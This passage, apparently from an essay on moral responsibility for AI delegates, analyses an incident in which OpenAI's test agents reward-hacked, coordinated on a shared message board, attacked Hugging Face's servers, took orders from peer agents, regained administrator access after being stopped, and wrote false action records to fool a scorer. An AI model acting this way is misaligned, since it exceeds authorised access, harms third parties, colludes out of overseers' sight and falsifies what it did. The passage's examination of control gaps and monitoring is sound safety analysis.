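A developer can shape a delegate's behavior through training, which Uber's operator and McGee could not do. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI says that rewards like this may have made the research model more likely to use similar methods during the test, which was not what the company wanted.

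On the reasons-based view, the arrangement failed the tracking condition. Unlike the drone, which could not recognize the soldiers' surrender, many of the agents could recognize the relevant moral reasons, but they did not reliably act on them. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Others called the activity unethical and refused to take part. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, this unreliability left a control gap that OpenAI had a duty to close.

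It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met, because knowledge and responsibility again fell to different people. Some people at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff had connected a message board to the tests in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know that the board existed or understand its significance.

OpenAI could end the tests at any time, and did so soon after the alert on July 19. On June 27 its staff knew that something was wrong but did not think it serious enough to stop the run. So the company lacked virtual control over the agents. Its new rule for the most severe alerts addresses this by requiring staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

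### Many agents at once

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. As with the general's thousand drone missions, an event that is unlikely in any one case can become likely across many. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one will do so is about 86 percent.

Unlike the drones, whose mistakes were independent of each other, the agents could use what any one of them discovered. On July 11 an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release data, and within hours hundreds of others were using or extending it. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during that period joined the attack. Most of these agents might never have attacked Hugging Face without the others, so a developer who tested each agent alone could badly underestimate the risk of running them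 together.

Sharing also weakens limits that apply to each agent separately. The agent that started the board passed its work to another with the same task and a much larger computing budget. Agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that might ruin their own chances but would give the others information. OpenAI would have needed to limit what the agents could do as a group, as the head office did when it fixed the total of two investments. Above all, it would have needed to prevent the agents from communicating.

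Stopping an agent did not always end its influence. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left in a shared system and used it to regain administrator access. Under Nyholm's kind of supervision, in which people examine one mission before starting the next, they would also have to check what the previous agents left behind.

The agents also took orders from one another, in a chain of command with no human at the top. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and some agents passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received tasks that came directly or indirectly from this coordinator. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated the message "GO" as permission, although the agent that sent it had no authority to give permission.

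In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, a person who refused to cheat could prevent a false report. In this attack, a single agent's refusal did much less, because other agents were ready to do the work. Roxin thought that a leader had more control when subordinates were replaceable. These agents were replaceable, but that gave OpenAI no control and made the attack harder to stop from within.

Supervising so many agents is too much work for people. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers say that the model made errors and that they can't rule out deception. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained false records of agents' actions, which the agents had created while testing ways to fool the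 scorer. The false records the researchers found were small and obvious, but the researchers could have missed more convincing ones.

Alerts create a similar problem. If monitoring software wrongly reports one agent in 100 each day, 20,000 agents produce 200 false alarms, and checking each for 30 minutes takes 100 hours of staff time a day. In the long term, OpenAI aims to have software shut down severe cases automatically. That would be fast enough, but another machine would then decide when to intervene, and people would control that decision mainly by setting the rules in advance.
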